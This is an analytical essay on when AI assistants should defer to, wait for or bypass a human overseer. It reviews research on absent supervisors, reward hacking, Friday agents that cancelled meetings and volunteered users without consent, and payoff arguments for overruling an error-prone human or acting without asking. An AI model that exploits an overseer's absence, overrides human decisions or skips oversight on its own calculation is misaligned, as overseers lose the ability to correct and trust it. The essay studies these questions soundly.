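If the assistant treats silence as consent, Alice is nearly useless as a safeguard when she answers 74% of requests, but excellent when she answers 26%. An assistant that knows her habits can match the better rule in each row by deciding for itself when she doesn't answer, leaving the folder alone in the first case and deleting it in the second. An assistant that ignores the pattern would delete the folder in both cases.

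*MILE* (2025), which presents a method for training robots from human interventions, gives some reason to expect the second habit. It models a person who steps in only if their own action looks considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. The required margin depends on the effort of intervening. In this model people let small mistakes pass and stop large ones, which favours the consent rule. But they have to decide before seeing the robot's move, so someone who wrongly trusts the robot will stay silent at a large mistake too.

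Whether people intervene also depends on what they notice. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled. Deleting the wrong folder looks like finishing a task quickly, so silence from supervisors like these would be little evidence that no such harm had occurred. The sample was small, and a robot arm is very different from an office assistant, but the pattern is plausible for anybody watching a screen.

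*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines how such patterns affect a machine that learns from them. An existing method, RLIF, trains a robot to behave so that people don't intervene. The method performs well when interventions are highly informative and gets worse as they become less so. The paper therefore drops the assumption that avoiding interventions is enough to identify the right behaviour. Alice's assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it treated a month without complaints as proof that it deletes the right folders.

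### A robot that learns who answers

An assistant can't apply any of these thresholds without an estimate of α. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey worked on this problem in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011), for robots that get lost in office buildings. Their robot can ask the occupant of a nearby office where it is, but the answer is advisory because the robot decides where to go.

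The model gives each location *s* its own human, with an availability α and an accuracy *q* (η in the paper). If the robot asks there, the probabilities are:

- P(no answer) = 1 − α_s
- P(any answer) = α_s
- *q*_s = P(correct answer) / α_s

A person who answers 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those answers gives a correct answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% and none 30%. Each answer reduces the robot's reward by λ_s, to account for the person's time and the interruption. An unanswered question doesn't reduce the reward, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that it didn't bother anyone.

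If nobody answers, the robot chooses the best action it could have taken without asking. Asking the same person again is pointless in this model because it yields the same response, whereas repeated readings from a noisy sensor can average out its errors.

If the robot incurs a penalty for asking only when someone answers, and silence carries no information, asking improves its expected payoff by α (the probability of an answer) times the difference between the answer's value and that penalty. A low α makes this gain small but can't make it negative, so availability affects where the robot should go more than whether it should ask once it is there. Rosenthal and colleagues simulated a route through their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices, and found that the robot's best plan was a longer route past people who were more likely to be in.

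The robot can also learn about its location from silence. In a small test problem, it picks a move that takes it to one person's office with probability 75% and to another's with probability 25%. The first person answers 70% of the time and the second 40%. If the robot asks and hears nothing, its confidence that it is at the first office falls from 75% to 60% under the model.

The robot doesn't know these availabilities at first and learns them as it works. At each step, it chooses at random between exploring and following its current plan. After an unanswered question, it lowers its availability estimate for every place it might be, in proportion to how likely it is to be there. After an answer, it raises the estimates in the same way. It calculates a new plan only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that an estimate has changed.

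In a simulation of 5,000 runs with people who were always accurate, the robot estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. It recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, while earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on problems of similar size. But learning the availabilities reduced its average reward to 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that already knew them and 4.7 for one that never explored. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their algorithm, because the robot that never explored earned very little whenever it started on the route with the less available person.

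The method has a flaw that its inventors acknowledge. When the robot is unsure whose door it is outside, it counts an unanswered question partly against each person it might have asked. Suppose that one person always answers and another never does. If the robot is outside the second person's door but 75% sure it is outside the first's, it will count three-quarters of the unanswered question against the person who always answers. Its estimates of how often each person answers may therefore never reach the true values, however long it keeps asking. The errors in the simulation were small but fit this explanation, since the higher estimate was too low and the lower one slightly too high. An assistant that writes to a shared inbox would have the same difficulty working out which colleague was away.

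*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a more recent paper, drops the assumption that an unanswered question carries no penalty. It models several AI agents that share one human, who is available with a fixed probability in each period. The model applies one penalty for sending a question and another for the human's time in answering it. A question stays open until the human gets to it, so a missing answer is only ever delayed. While waiting, the agent can search old records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one.

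Besides the three fallbacks, the agent can keep looking for the human. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do gives up after five failed attempts if the human is available half the time. With the same costs but a human available only one period in ten, Wang and colleagues' formula gives seven attempts. The model treats availability as independent from one period to the next and assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't cover the case where Alice is busy and stops answering exactly when a folder matters.

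### Learning when nobody is watching

In an assistance game, losing a folder that Alice needs is worth −20 whether or not she is there to complain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards, a penalty that the human supplies may disappear when the human leaves.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a small test called the absent supervisor. An agent on a grid gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. If the agent takes a shortcut across a certain tile, it loses 30 points, but only when the supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long way every time, so their hidden score applies the penalty even when the supervisor is absent. An agent that only maximises its visible reward will take the shortcut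 whenever the supervisor is away.

Leike and colleagues suggested random inspections as one remedy. If the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, a 50% chance of supervision would make the expected penalty 15, enough to deter it from any shortcut that saves fewer than 15 steps. The deterrent works only while the agent doesn't know whether the supervisor is present. An assistant that shares Alice's payoff doesn't need deterring, but it will still behave differently in her absence if her silence returns the choice to it, because it then knows less.

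Language models also do badly on this test, but apparently for a different reason. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four models from 2025 on a text version without explaining the rewards. All four preferred the hazardous path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The gap of 14.7 is about half of the 30-point penalty, as one would expect if the model crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. Since the models also crossed it under supervision, the gap is poor evidence that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

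Another approach is to prevent the agent from learning from unsupervised actions. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on human feedback in a similar gridworld, always with the supervisor present, and then removed the supervisor. The agent took the best route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other 4. Because the supervisor's absence produced no training signal, the agent could not learn that it would then go unpenalized for taking the shortcut.

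*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) treats absence more generally. In its framework, every action has a true reward, which a separate "monitor", possibly a person, reveals or hides. If a supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards but the task stays the same. Likewise, in the assistance game, Alice's absence removes information without changing the stakes.

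Some rewards may never become visible, for instance if no supervisor ever works in the evening. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" if none of its rewards are ever observable. For rewards that stay hidden after enough attempts, the algorithm by Kazemipour and colleagues assumes the worst. In their example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which may be a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent learns to go up, even if the unseen object is the chest. With pessimism alone, it would also avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm has a second component that makes the agent look for them first. By the same principle, Alice's assistant would leave alone any kind of folder she had never replied about.

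If Alice replies only sometimes, the assistant can correct for the missing replies. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) includes a standard correction among its baselines, weighting each observed reward by one over the probability of observing it. If Alice replies to half the questions about small folders and a tenth of those about large ones, each reply about a small folder counts twice and each reply about a large one ten times. In the paper's set-up, the probability of observing a reward depends only on features that the learner can see, such as folder size in this example. The correction fails if, among folders that look identical to the assistant, Alice is less likely to reply about the ones she needs. Her replies would then make deletion look safer than it is, and collecting more of them would not remove the error.

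## How does the incentive change when answers are slow or costly?

So far, asking Alice a question has taken no time or effort. In practice, she has to stop what she is doing to read it, and her assistant may have to pause its work until she replies. Her answers are still always correct, so deferring to her and asking her are equivalent, and the assistant has to decide whether an answer is worth the interruption and any delay.

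### A price on every question

Suppose that each question reduces the shared payoff by *c*, whether or not Alice replies, and that silence returns the choice to the assistant. Write Δ₁, as before, for the incentive when she always answers. Asking adds αΔ₁ to the expected payoff and takes away *c*, so it is worthwhile only if

αΔ₁ > *c*

For the folder that Alice needs with probability 20%, Δ₁ is 4, so if *c* is 1, the assistant should ask whenever she answers more than a quarter of the time. The assistant that was 90% sure about the hotel has a Δ₁ of only 0.5, so with the same *c* it should never ask, even if she always answers. Under Theorem 1, every uncertain assistant has a reason to consult a perfect human, but once *c* is above zero, the expected benefit of asking must also exceed *c*.

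If only answered questions have a cost, as for Rosenthal and colleagues' lost robot, asking is worthwhile when Δ₁ > *c*. Wang and colleagues use separate costs for notifying the human and for answering. If these are, say, 0.5 and 1, asking about the folder is worthwhile when α(4 − 1) > 0.5, so Alice has to answer more than about 17% of the time.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its final choice, subtracts the cost of asking, and asks only if the result is positive. A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level, but this ignores the stakes. If the folder's payoffs were 1 and −2 instead of 10 and −20, the assistant would be just as unsure, but Δ₁ would be 0.4, so a question with a cost of 1 would not be worth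 asking. The tests included guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, and diagnosing an illness, where it was worth 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the costs themselves, so the results show that an agent can respond sensibly to a given cost, but they don't measure how much a question burdens a person.

A question is worth less if Alice can easily undo a mistake. Suppose deleted folders go to a recycle bin, so that deleting one she needs is worth −2 to her instead of −20. Deleting without asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and Δ₁ falls to 0.4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into an assistance game played in conversation. Its assistant compares asking first with acting and letting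 the user correct it. On ambiguous factual questions with easy corrections, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, with roughly a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users in both tests.

In that game, the reward for reaching the user's goal comes only when the conversation ends, so a wrong first attempt loses no more than the penalty assigned to it. This is realistic for a wrong answer in a chat, but for a deleted folder it is realistic only if Alice notices the loss before the bin empties. If she notices soon enough only half the time, Δ₁ rises back to 2.2, and asking a question with a penalty of 1 is worthwhile again.

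### Is it incorrigible to act without asking?

An assistant that follows the cost rule will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters. The argument for concern starts with long, complicated plans. People struggle to judge these, so a careful assistant would split each plan into small steps and ask about every step. But the number of questions grows with the number of steps, and an assistant that maximises the shared payoff will skip many of them. Each time it skips a question it acts at once, which counts as incorrigible in the off-switch game.

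A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be fully corrigible but almost useless. An assistant can skip such questions and still value feedback and shut down when told to.

Now suppose the assistant is clearing out 200 old files, and Alice independently needs each one with probability 1%. Deleting a file is worth 0.5 if it is clutter and −20 if she needs it, and each question lowers the payoff by 0.3. Asking about a file avoids an expected loss of only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the assistant deletes all 200 without asking. On average it destroys two files that she needs, for a loss of 40, whereas asking 200 questions would have lowered the payoff by 60. Deleting without asking is therefore the better choice by the payoff they share, even though there is an 87% chance that she loses at least one file she needs. A single message listing all 200 files would be better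 still, provided that checking the list lowered the payoff by less than 40.

If being corrigible means accepting correction without resisting it, this assistant is corrigible as long as Alice can still interrupt it while it deletes. The off-switch game can't represent that case, because acting at once in the game means both not asking Alice and leaving her no chance to intervene. The more relaxed view seems right here.

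A wrong starting belief, already a problem for Theorem 1, is a stronger reason for concern. An assistant that underestimates how many of the files Alice needs will ask about none of them and never get the answers that would reveal its mistake. Defenders of the relaxed view accept that it depends on well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning that things the assistant considers 1% likely happen about 1% of the time.

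### How long to wait

Delay is a price that grows while the assistant waits. Suppose that each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by *w*. Alice is certainly at her desk, and she is as likely to reply in the next minute as in any other, however long she has already taken. If her mean reply time is *m* minutes, waiting costs *wm* on average and gains Δ₁, so it is worthwhile if

*m* < Δ₁ / *w*

With Δ₁ = 4 and *w* = 0.1, the limit on the expected wait is 40 minutes. Because her reply rate is constant, half an hour of silence doesn't change the expected remaining wait. So if waiting was right at the start, the assistant should keep waiting until she replies.

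The answer changes if Alice may be absent. The following illustration uses invented figures and is not a published result. Alice is present with probability 0.8, in which case she replies at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute, or after 10 minutes on average. Otherwise she never replies. When the assistant stops waiting, it deletes the folder, as it would have done without asking.

1. A present Alice stays silent for *t* minutes with probability e^(−0.1*t*), and an absent Alice is certain to stay silent. After *t* minutes of silence, the probability that she is present is therefore 0.8e^(−0.1*t*) / (0.8e^(−0.1*t*) + 0.2).
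2. A reply is worth 4 more than giving up. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 per minute if she is present, so waiting gains 0.4 × P(present) per minute and loses 0.1.
3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while P(present) is above 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%.
4. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The odds start at 4 to 1 and shrink by the factor e^(−0.1*t*), so the assistant should give up when 4e^(−0.1*t*) = 1/3. This gives *t* = 10 ln 12, or about 25 minutes.

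The probability that she is present falls from 80% to 60% after 10 minutes of silence and to 35% after 20. It never rises while she is silent, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it stays that way. The table compares different time limits.

| Assistant gives up after | Chance of a reply by then | Average wait | Gain over deleting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 31% | 4 minutes | 0.84 |
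| 25 minutes | 73% | 12 minutes | 1.70 |
| 60 minutes | 80% | 20 minutes | 1.19 |
| 120 minutes | 80% | 32 minutes | 0.00 |

With a two-hour limit, the delay cancels out the benefit of the answers. With the best limit, the assistant destroys a needed folder about 5% of the time, compared with 20% if it never asks.

The general formula for the time limit is

*T* = *m* · ln[ α/(1 − α) · (Δ₁/(*wm*) − 1) ]

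Higher stakes extend the waiting limit surprisingly little, since doubling Δ₁ to 8 raises it only from 25 to 33 minutes. Doubt about whether Alice is present matters much more if she is slow to answer. If she takes 30 minutes on average, an assistant that is certain she is present should wait indefinitely, but one that sees a 20% chance that she is away should give up after about 9 minutes.

How much an assistant loses by waiting also depends on whether it has other work to do. Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can lead an assistant to ask sooner. An assistant with nothing else to do may search its records first, because waiting for a person would waste its time. If it still has work that doesn't depend on the answer, it can ask at once and work while it waits. In one of their examples, one unit of such work raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting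 an assistant withdraw a question can also raise this chance, while lowering the total cost. The number of questions an assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

### Handing over control and taking it back

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe these problems in a working system in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software office assistants called the Electric Elves for more than six months. Each user had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker.

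The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to leave a decision to the user. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user would come. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. When they ran this version around the clock, one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

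Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover was too rigid, and replaced it with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of moves. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D buys time by changing the arrangements. In the strategy H(5)A, for example, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent takes over. The expected utility of a strategy is

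EU = ∫ P(*t*) · [Q(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

Here P(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, Q(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in control then, and W(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long. If the human has control until time *T* and the agent then decides at once, this becomes

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(*t*) · [Q_H(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t* + P(no reply by *T*) · [Q_A(*T*) − W(*T*)]

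For the folder, Q_H is 8, Q_A is 4 and W(*t*) is 0.1*t*. With a 25-minute limit, the formula gives 5.70, which is the 4 from deleting at once plus the 1.70 gain in the table.

Scerri and colleagues prove that the agent should plan to take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the human decide instead. If waiting costs rise steadily and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back. If the costs accelerate or replies become less likely, it may have to. When the agent doubts that Alice is there, it should consider a reply less likely the longer it waits.

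For the Elves, the harm from waiting did grow faster over time, because a room full of people became more annoyed with every minute. Users took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. With the folder's figures and a 40-minute limit, only the answer from the office computer would be worth waiting for. The researchers calculated that waiting indefinitely was a very poor strategy for every combination of user location and meeting importance. The five-minute limit worked well when Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's were ten times better. No single strategy did reasonably well in every situation.

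Postponing a decision can help when neither waiting nor acting is attractive. Friday could delay a meeting by 15 minutes, which inconvenienced everyone but reduced the pressure to decide immediately. A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than the inconvenience it causes. In this example, it is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer or is unlikely to answer at all.

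If waiting is harmful because Alice's disk is nearly full, her assistant could similarly move the folder to a spare drive, at a loss of 0.5, and wait until the next day without further loss. Its gain over deleting at once would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.7, compared with 1.70 for the best time limit.

The final version of Friday planned its sequence of moves in advance and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, though they were among its users. They also found that people sometimes wanted to overrule the calculation, so they let users forbid certain actions or require Friday to leave particular decisions to the user.

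### Answers that arrive too late

An answer may be less useful if it arrives late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding a fact from AI agents and supplying it partway through the task. They used four language models and 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

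On one set of tasks with a missing goal, agents solved 80% if they knew the goal from the start and 40% if they never learned it. They solved 78% when given the goal after 10% of the expected work, 50% after 30%, and 39% after 70%, which was no better than never learning it.

A late answer could also do harm. When agents weren't told which data to use, they solved 33% of tasks, compared with 46% if they were told after 10% of the work and 25% if they were told after 90%. Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks. In code repair, however, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work solved 68% of tasks, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. This result is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

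Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to how much of the work already depends on the missing fact. An answer can improve only the work the agent hasn't yet committed. Their agents kept working on a guess and accumulated mistakes. An agent that stops and waits avoids those mistakes but loses time.

This effect would shorten the time limit for the folder. Suppose the benefit of Alice's answer starts at 4 and halves every 14 minutes because other work keeps building on the assistant's guess. With the same reply times and doubt about her presence, the assistant should stop waiting after about 14 minutes instead of 25.

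The facts may also change between the question and the answer. Alice might approve the deletion at noon, not knowing that a colleague has saved a contract in the folder since the assistant asked. If there is a 10% chance of such a change, deleting after her "yes" is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, not 10. A second question would then be worth up to 2. The assistant could avoid needing one by initially asking her to approve the deletion on condition that nobody changes the folder in the meantime.

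### When there is no safe way to wait

The off-switch game sets the value of stopping at zero. That suits a folder, which can sit untouched for an hour without hurting anyone, but not a car in traffic, where waiting can do harm. In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about 30% of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow replies added to the congestion.

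The local transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

A request for help that is sensible from one car can be harmful when hundreds of cars send one at once. The blackout increased the number of requests, the time needed to answer them and the harm caused by stopped cars, all at the same time. If a team can answer 10 requests a minute, the simplest queue model gives an average response time of half a minute when 8 requests arrive each minute, and 2 minutes when 9.5 arrive. When more than 10 arrive each minute, the backlog grows until the surge ends.

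A car that compares only its own αΔ₁ with its own *c* ignores the delay it causes others. Wang and colleagues calculate this delay for pairs of agents that share one human. Suppose the human is available half the time, and two stalled agents lose 4 and 1 per period while they wait. If the human answers the more urgent one first, the other waits two extra periods on average and loses 2. They also prove that no rule that scores each question separately always picks the right one to answer next. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these pairwise delays reduced losses by 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

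Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Part of Waymo's remedy was to have the cars request help less often. It began giving them information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which lowers Δ₁ in the model. To gain time during the blackout, it also paused the service and directed cars to pull over and park. SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't judge whether hiring more operators would have been better than reducing requests.

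### The Oversight Game

In the Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati write the price of a question into the players' shared reward. As before, the agent acts or asks while the human trusts or oversees, and oversight has an effect only if the agent asks. In their gridworld, both players lose 50 if an unsafe action goes ahead, 0.1 if the agent asks and 0.1 if the human oversees. For an action with a 20% chance of being unsafe, the average payoffs are:

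| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −10 | −10.1 |
| Agent asks | −10.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also stable for the agent to act without asking and the human to trust it. If the human isn't overseeing, asking only lowers the payoff by 0.1, and if the agent isn't asking, overseeing does the same. The agent gains by asking only if it expects the human to oversee more than 0.1 / 10 = 1% of the time.

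Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pairs of strategies exist, one pair requires the least oversight, and neither player can cut back further without making it unsafe. This doesn't guarantee that two learners will find that pair. In the gridworld, both players began by asking and overseeing about half the time, far above the 1% threshold. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero as both cut back to about 28%. Learning would have a much less promising start if the overseer had already stopped reading requests.

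Another of their theorems shows that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting alone, the human doesn't lose, provided that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. This is true almost by definition when the two share a single payoff. The more informative result allows their interests to differ slightly. If each player's private interests change its reward by at most κ per step, the switch can reduce the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the gridworld's γ of 0.99, a κ of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe move. The guarantee is therefore weak for long tasks unless the interests match very closely.

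Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the overseer. The tasks had gaps in their instructions, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock without specifying for how long. At risky steps, the trained agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. Small penalties were thus enough to teach the agent to ask selectively, but its overseer was learning from the same rewards and never got tired. They leave tests with real people to future work.

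By design, the human in the game cannot stop an agent that doesn't ask. Asking is therefore the only safeguard, and a designer who sets the penalty for asking too high removes it.

### Requests that make people less willing to help

The Oversight Game applies the same penalty of 0.1 to every question. With real people, frequent questions may also reduce α, the chance that they answer at all. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, tested this with 140 people who did computer maintenance in a simulated office. A robot crossed their path 20 times and, in 20% to 100% of these encounters, asked them to lead it to a room.

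People led the robot to the right room 29% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time. They helped much less when they were busy. How often the robot had already asked made no significant difference when people had time to spare, but the busier they were, the more its earlier requests reduced their likelihood of helping.

Leading a robot down a corridor takes more effort than approving a deletion, and some participants felt the robot should ask the staff responsible for it. Alice may be more patient with her own assistant. The study is evidence that frequent requests can reduce help from busy people, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for her.

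Even a small effect could matter, because it applies to every later question. Suppose each question makes Alice one percentage point less likely to answer each of the next 100, all with a Δ₁ of 4. The assistant then loses 0.01 × 4 × 100 = 4 in expected value from future answers, which equals the value of a guaranteed answer to the present question. An assistant that applies the cost rule to one question at a time would miss this loss and ask too often.

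Nanavati and colleagues built a robot that takes the effect into account by estimating how helpful each person is, how busy they are and how often it has recently asked them. In a second study, it performed about 1.5 times as well as robots that considered only the person or only the situation. It asked less often but received more help on average.

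## How does the incentive change when the human is often wrong?

Now suppose that Alice replies to every question immediately and answering is no burden to her, but she sometimes mixes up her folders. Her accuracy, *q*, is the probability that her answer is right, and it is the same whether the folder is clutter or something she needs. Her mistakes come from faulty judgement rather than missing information, which is the problem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

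### How accurate must a binding answer be?

If her answer is binding, the assistant deletes the folder when she says yes and leaves it alone when she says no. She allows the deletion of clutter with probability *q*, which contributes 0.8 × 10 × *q* = 8*q*. She wrongly allows the deletion of a folder she needs with probability 1 − *q*, which takes away 0.2 × 20 × (1 − *q*) = 4(1 − *q*). Proposing is therefore worth 12*q* − 4. Deleting without asking is still worth 4, so

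Δ = 12*q* − 8

Δ is positive only when *q* is above two-thirds. At 90% accuracy Δ is 2.8, but at 60% it is −0.8, so the assistant does better by deleting the folder without asking.

It may seem odd that obeying someone who beats a coin toss can do harm. The reason is that the assistant already has a well-founded leaning of its own, and a mistaken refusal overrides it. Write G for the expected gain from good actions and L for the expected loss from bad ones, which are 8 and 4 here. Deferring to a binding answer is worthwhile if

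*q* > max(G, L) / (G + L)

The threshold is one-half when G and L are equal, and it approaches 1 as the assistant becomes more confident. For the assistant that was 90% sure about the hotel, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so Alice has to be right more than 98.8% of the time. An error rate of 2% was therefore enough to make deferring a mistake in Neth's example.

Alice is as likely to need the second folder as not. Its G is 5 and its L is 10, so the threshold is again two-thirds. But an assistant that doesn't trust her answer about this folder will leave it alone, which at worst wastes some disk space. So human error gives the assistant a reason to bypass Alice only when the assistant already favours acting.

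The assistant may not know *q* either. Because the value of proposing rises in a straight line with *q*, an assistant that maximises expected value needs only its average estimate of *q*. If it thinks Alice is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, it uses 70%, finds that Δ is 0.4, and defers. A more cautious assistant might use Γ-maximin, which ranks each option by its worst expected result over a range of plausible probabilities. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) studies how much information is worth to someone who follows such a rule. The cautious assistant plans for an accuracy of 50%, values the proposal at 2, and deletes the folder without asking. Being cautious about Alice's accuracy makes it less deferential, although it would leave the folder alone if it were cautious enough about the folder.

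### Advice that the assistant may overrule

If Alice's answer is advisory, the assistant can work out what each reply implies and delete whenever doing so raises the expected payoff. Deleting after a "yes" contributes 12*q* − 4, which is positive when *q* is above one-third. Deleting after a "no" contributes 8(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 8 − 12*q*, which is positive when *q* is below two-thirds.

| Accuracy | Use the assistant makes of advice | Value of asking for advice | Value of obeying |
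|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Follows it | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | Deletes whatever she says | 4 | 3.2 |
| 50% | Deletes whatever she says | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | Does the opposite | 5.6 | −1.6 |

Advice never lowers the value below the 4 that the assistant could get alone. But when *q* is between one-third and two-thirds, advice doesn't raise it either, because the assistant would delete the folder after either reply. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that, in general, information has zero value exactly when the act chosen beforehand remains optimal after every possible signal. In that range, even a tiny penalty for asking would make the assistant better off not asking.

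Noise can therefore turn the incentive to obey into an incentive to disobey, but it can at most reduce the incentive to ask to zero. Iskandar finds a similar difference for people who work with a range of probabilities. Free information never has negative value for them if they may ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it.

An assistant that asks Alice and then ignores her may be worse for her than these values suggest. When her answers are 60% accurate, the assistant deletes a folder she needs 8% of the time if her answer is binding and 20% of the time if it is advisory, the same as if it had never asked. The assistant accepts the extra losses because obeying her would also leave 32% of folders as undeleted clutter. This trade is right only if its figures for the two kinds of mistake are correct. Smitha Milli and colleagues analysed this kind of disobedience in 2017.

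### A human who is both unreliable and often away

If silence means stop, a proposal helps only when Alice is both present and right. Proposing is worth α(12*q* − 4), which is 6.8α at 90% accuracy. For that to exceed 4, she has to answer at least 59% of the time, compared with 50% when her answers were perfect. The required answer rate rises to 71% if her accuracy is 80%, and to 91% if her accuracy is 70%.

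If the assistant decides for itself whenever the human doesn't answer, the gain from asking is Δ = α(12*q* − 8). Asking then helps only if her accuracy, *q*, is above two thirds, and the gain is proportional to her availability, α. If each question also lowers the payoff by 1, a human who is right 90% of the time has to answer more than about 36% of questions for asking to help, up from 25% for one who is always right.

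Below two-thirds accuracy, however, a higher α lowers the payoff. If Alice is right 60% of the time, the payoff falls by 0.8 when she always answers, but by only 0.08 when she answers a tenth of the time. An assistant obliged to ask her and obey any reply therefore gains by asking when she is away, which it had no reason to do when her answers were perfect.

### Refusing good actions and allowing bad ones

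Alice can err by blocking harmless deletions or by letting harmful ones through, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. Wängberg and colleagues treat them separately, and allow any belief about U instead of only a normal distribution. Their calculation needs five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how reliable the human is in each case.

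Write *r*₊ for the probability that she allows a good action and *r*₋ for the probability that she stops a bad one. Proposing is then worth

P(U ≥ 0) · *r*₊ · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · (1 − *r*₋) · E[U | U < 0]

For the first folder this is 8*r*₊ − 4(1 − *r*₋). Deleting without asking is better when 8(1 − *r*₊) is larger than 4*r*₋, which means that the good deletions she would block are worth more than the bad ones she would prevent. (The published theorem has *r*₋ where 1 − *r*₋ belongs, and the corollary that compares acting with asking could never favour acting as printed. The formulas here correct both.)

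| Alice's habit | Allows clutter | Stops needed | Overall accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Errs equally both ways | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Refuses when in doubt | 60% | 100% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 20% | −4 |

Alice is equally accurate overall with either of the first two habits, but only the second makes her worth consulting. The doubtful Alice is more useful than the Alice who approves everything, even though she is wrong more often.

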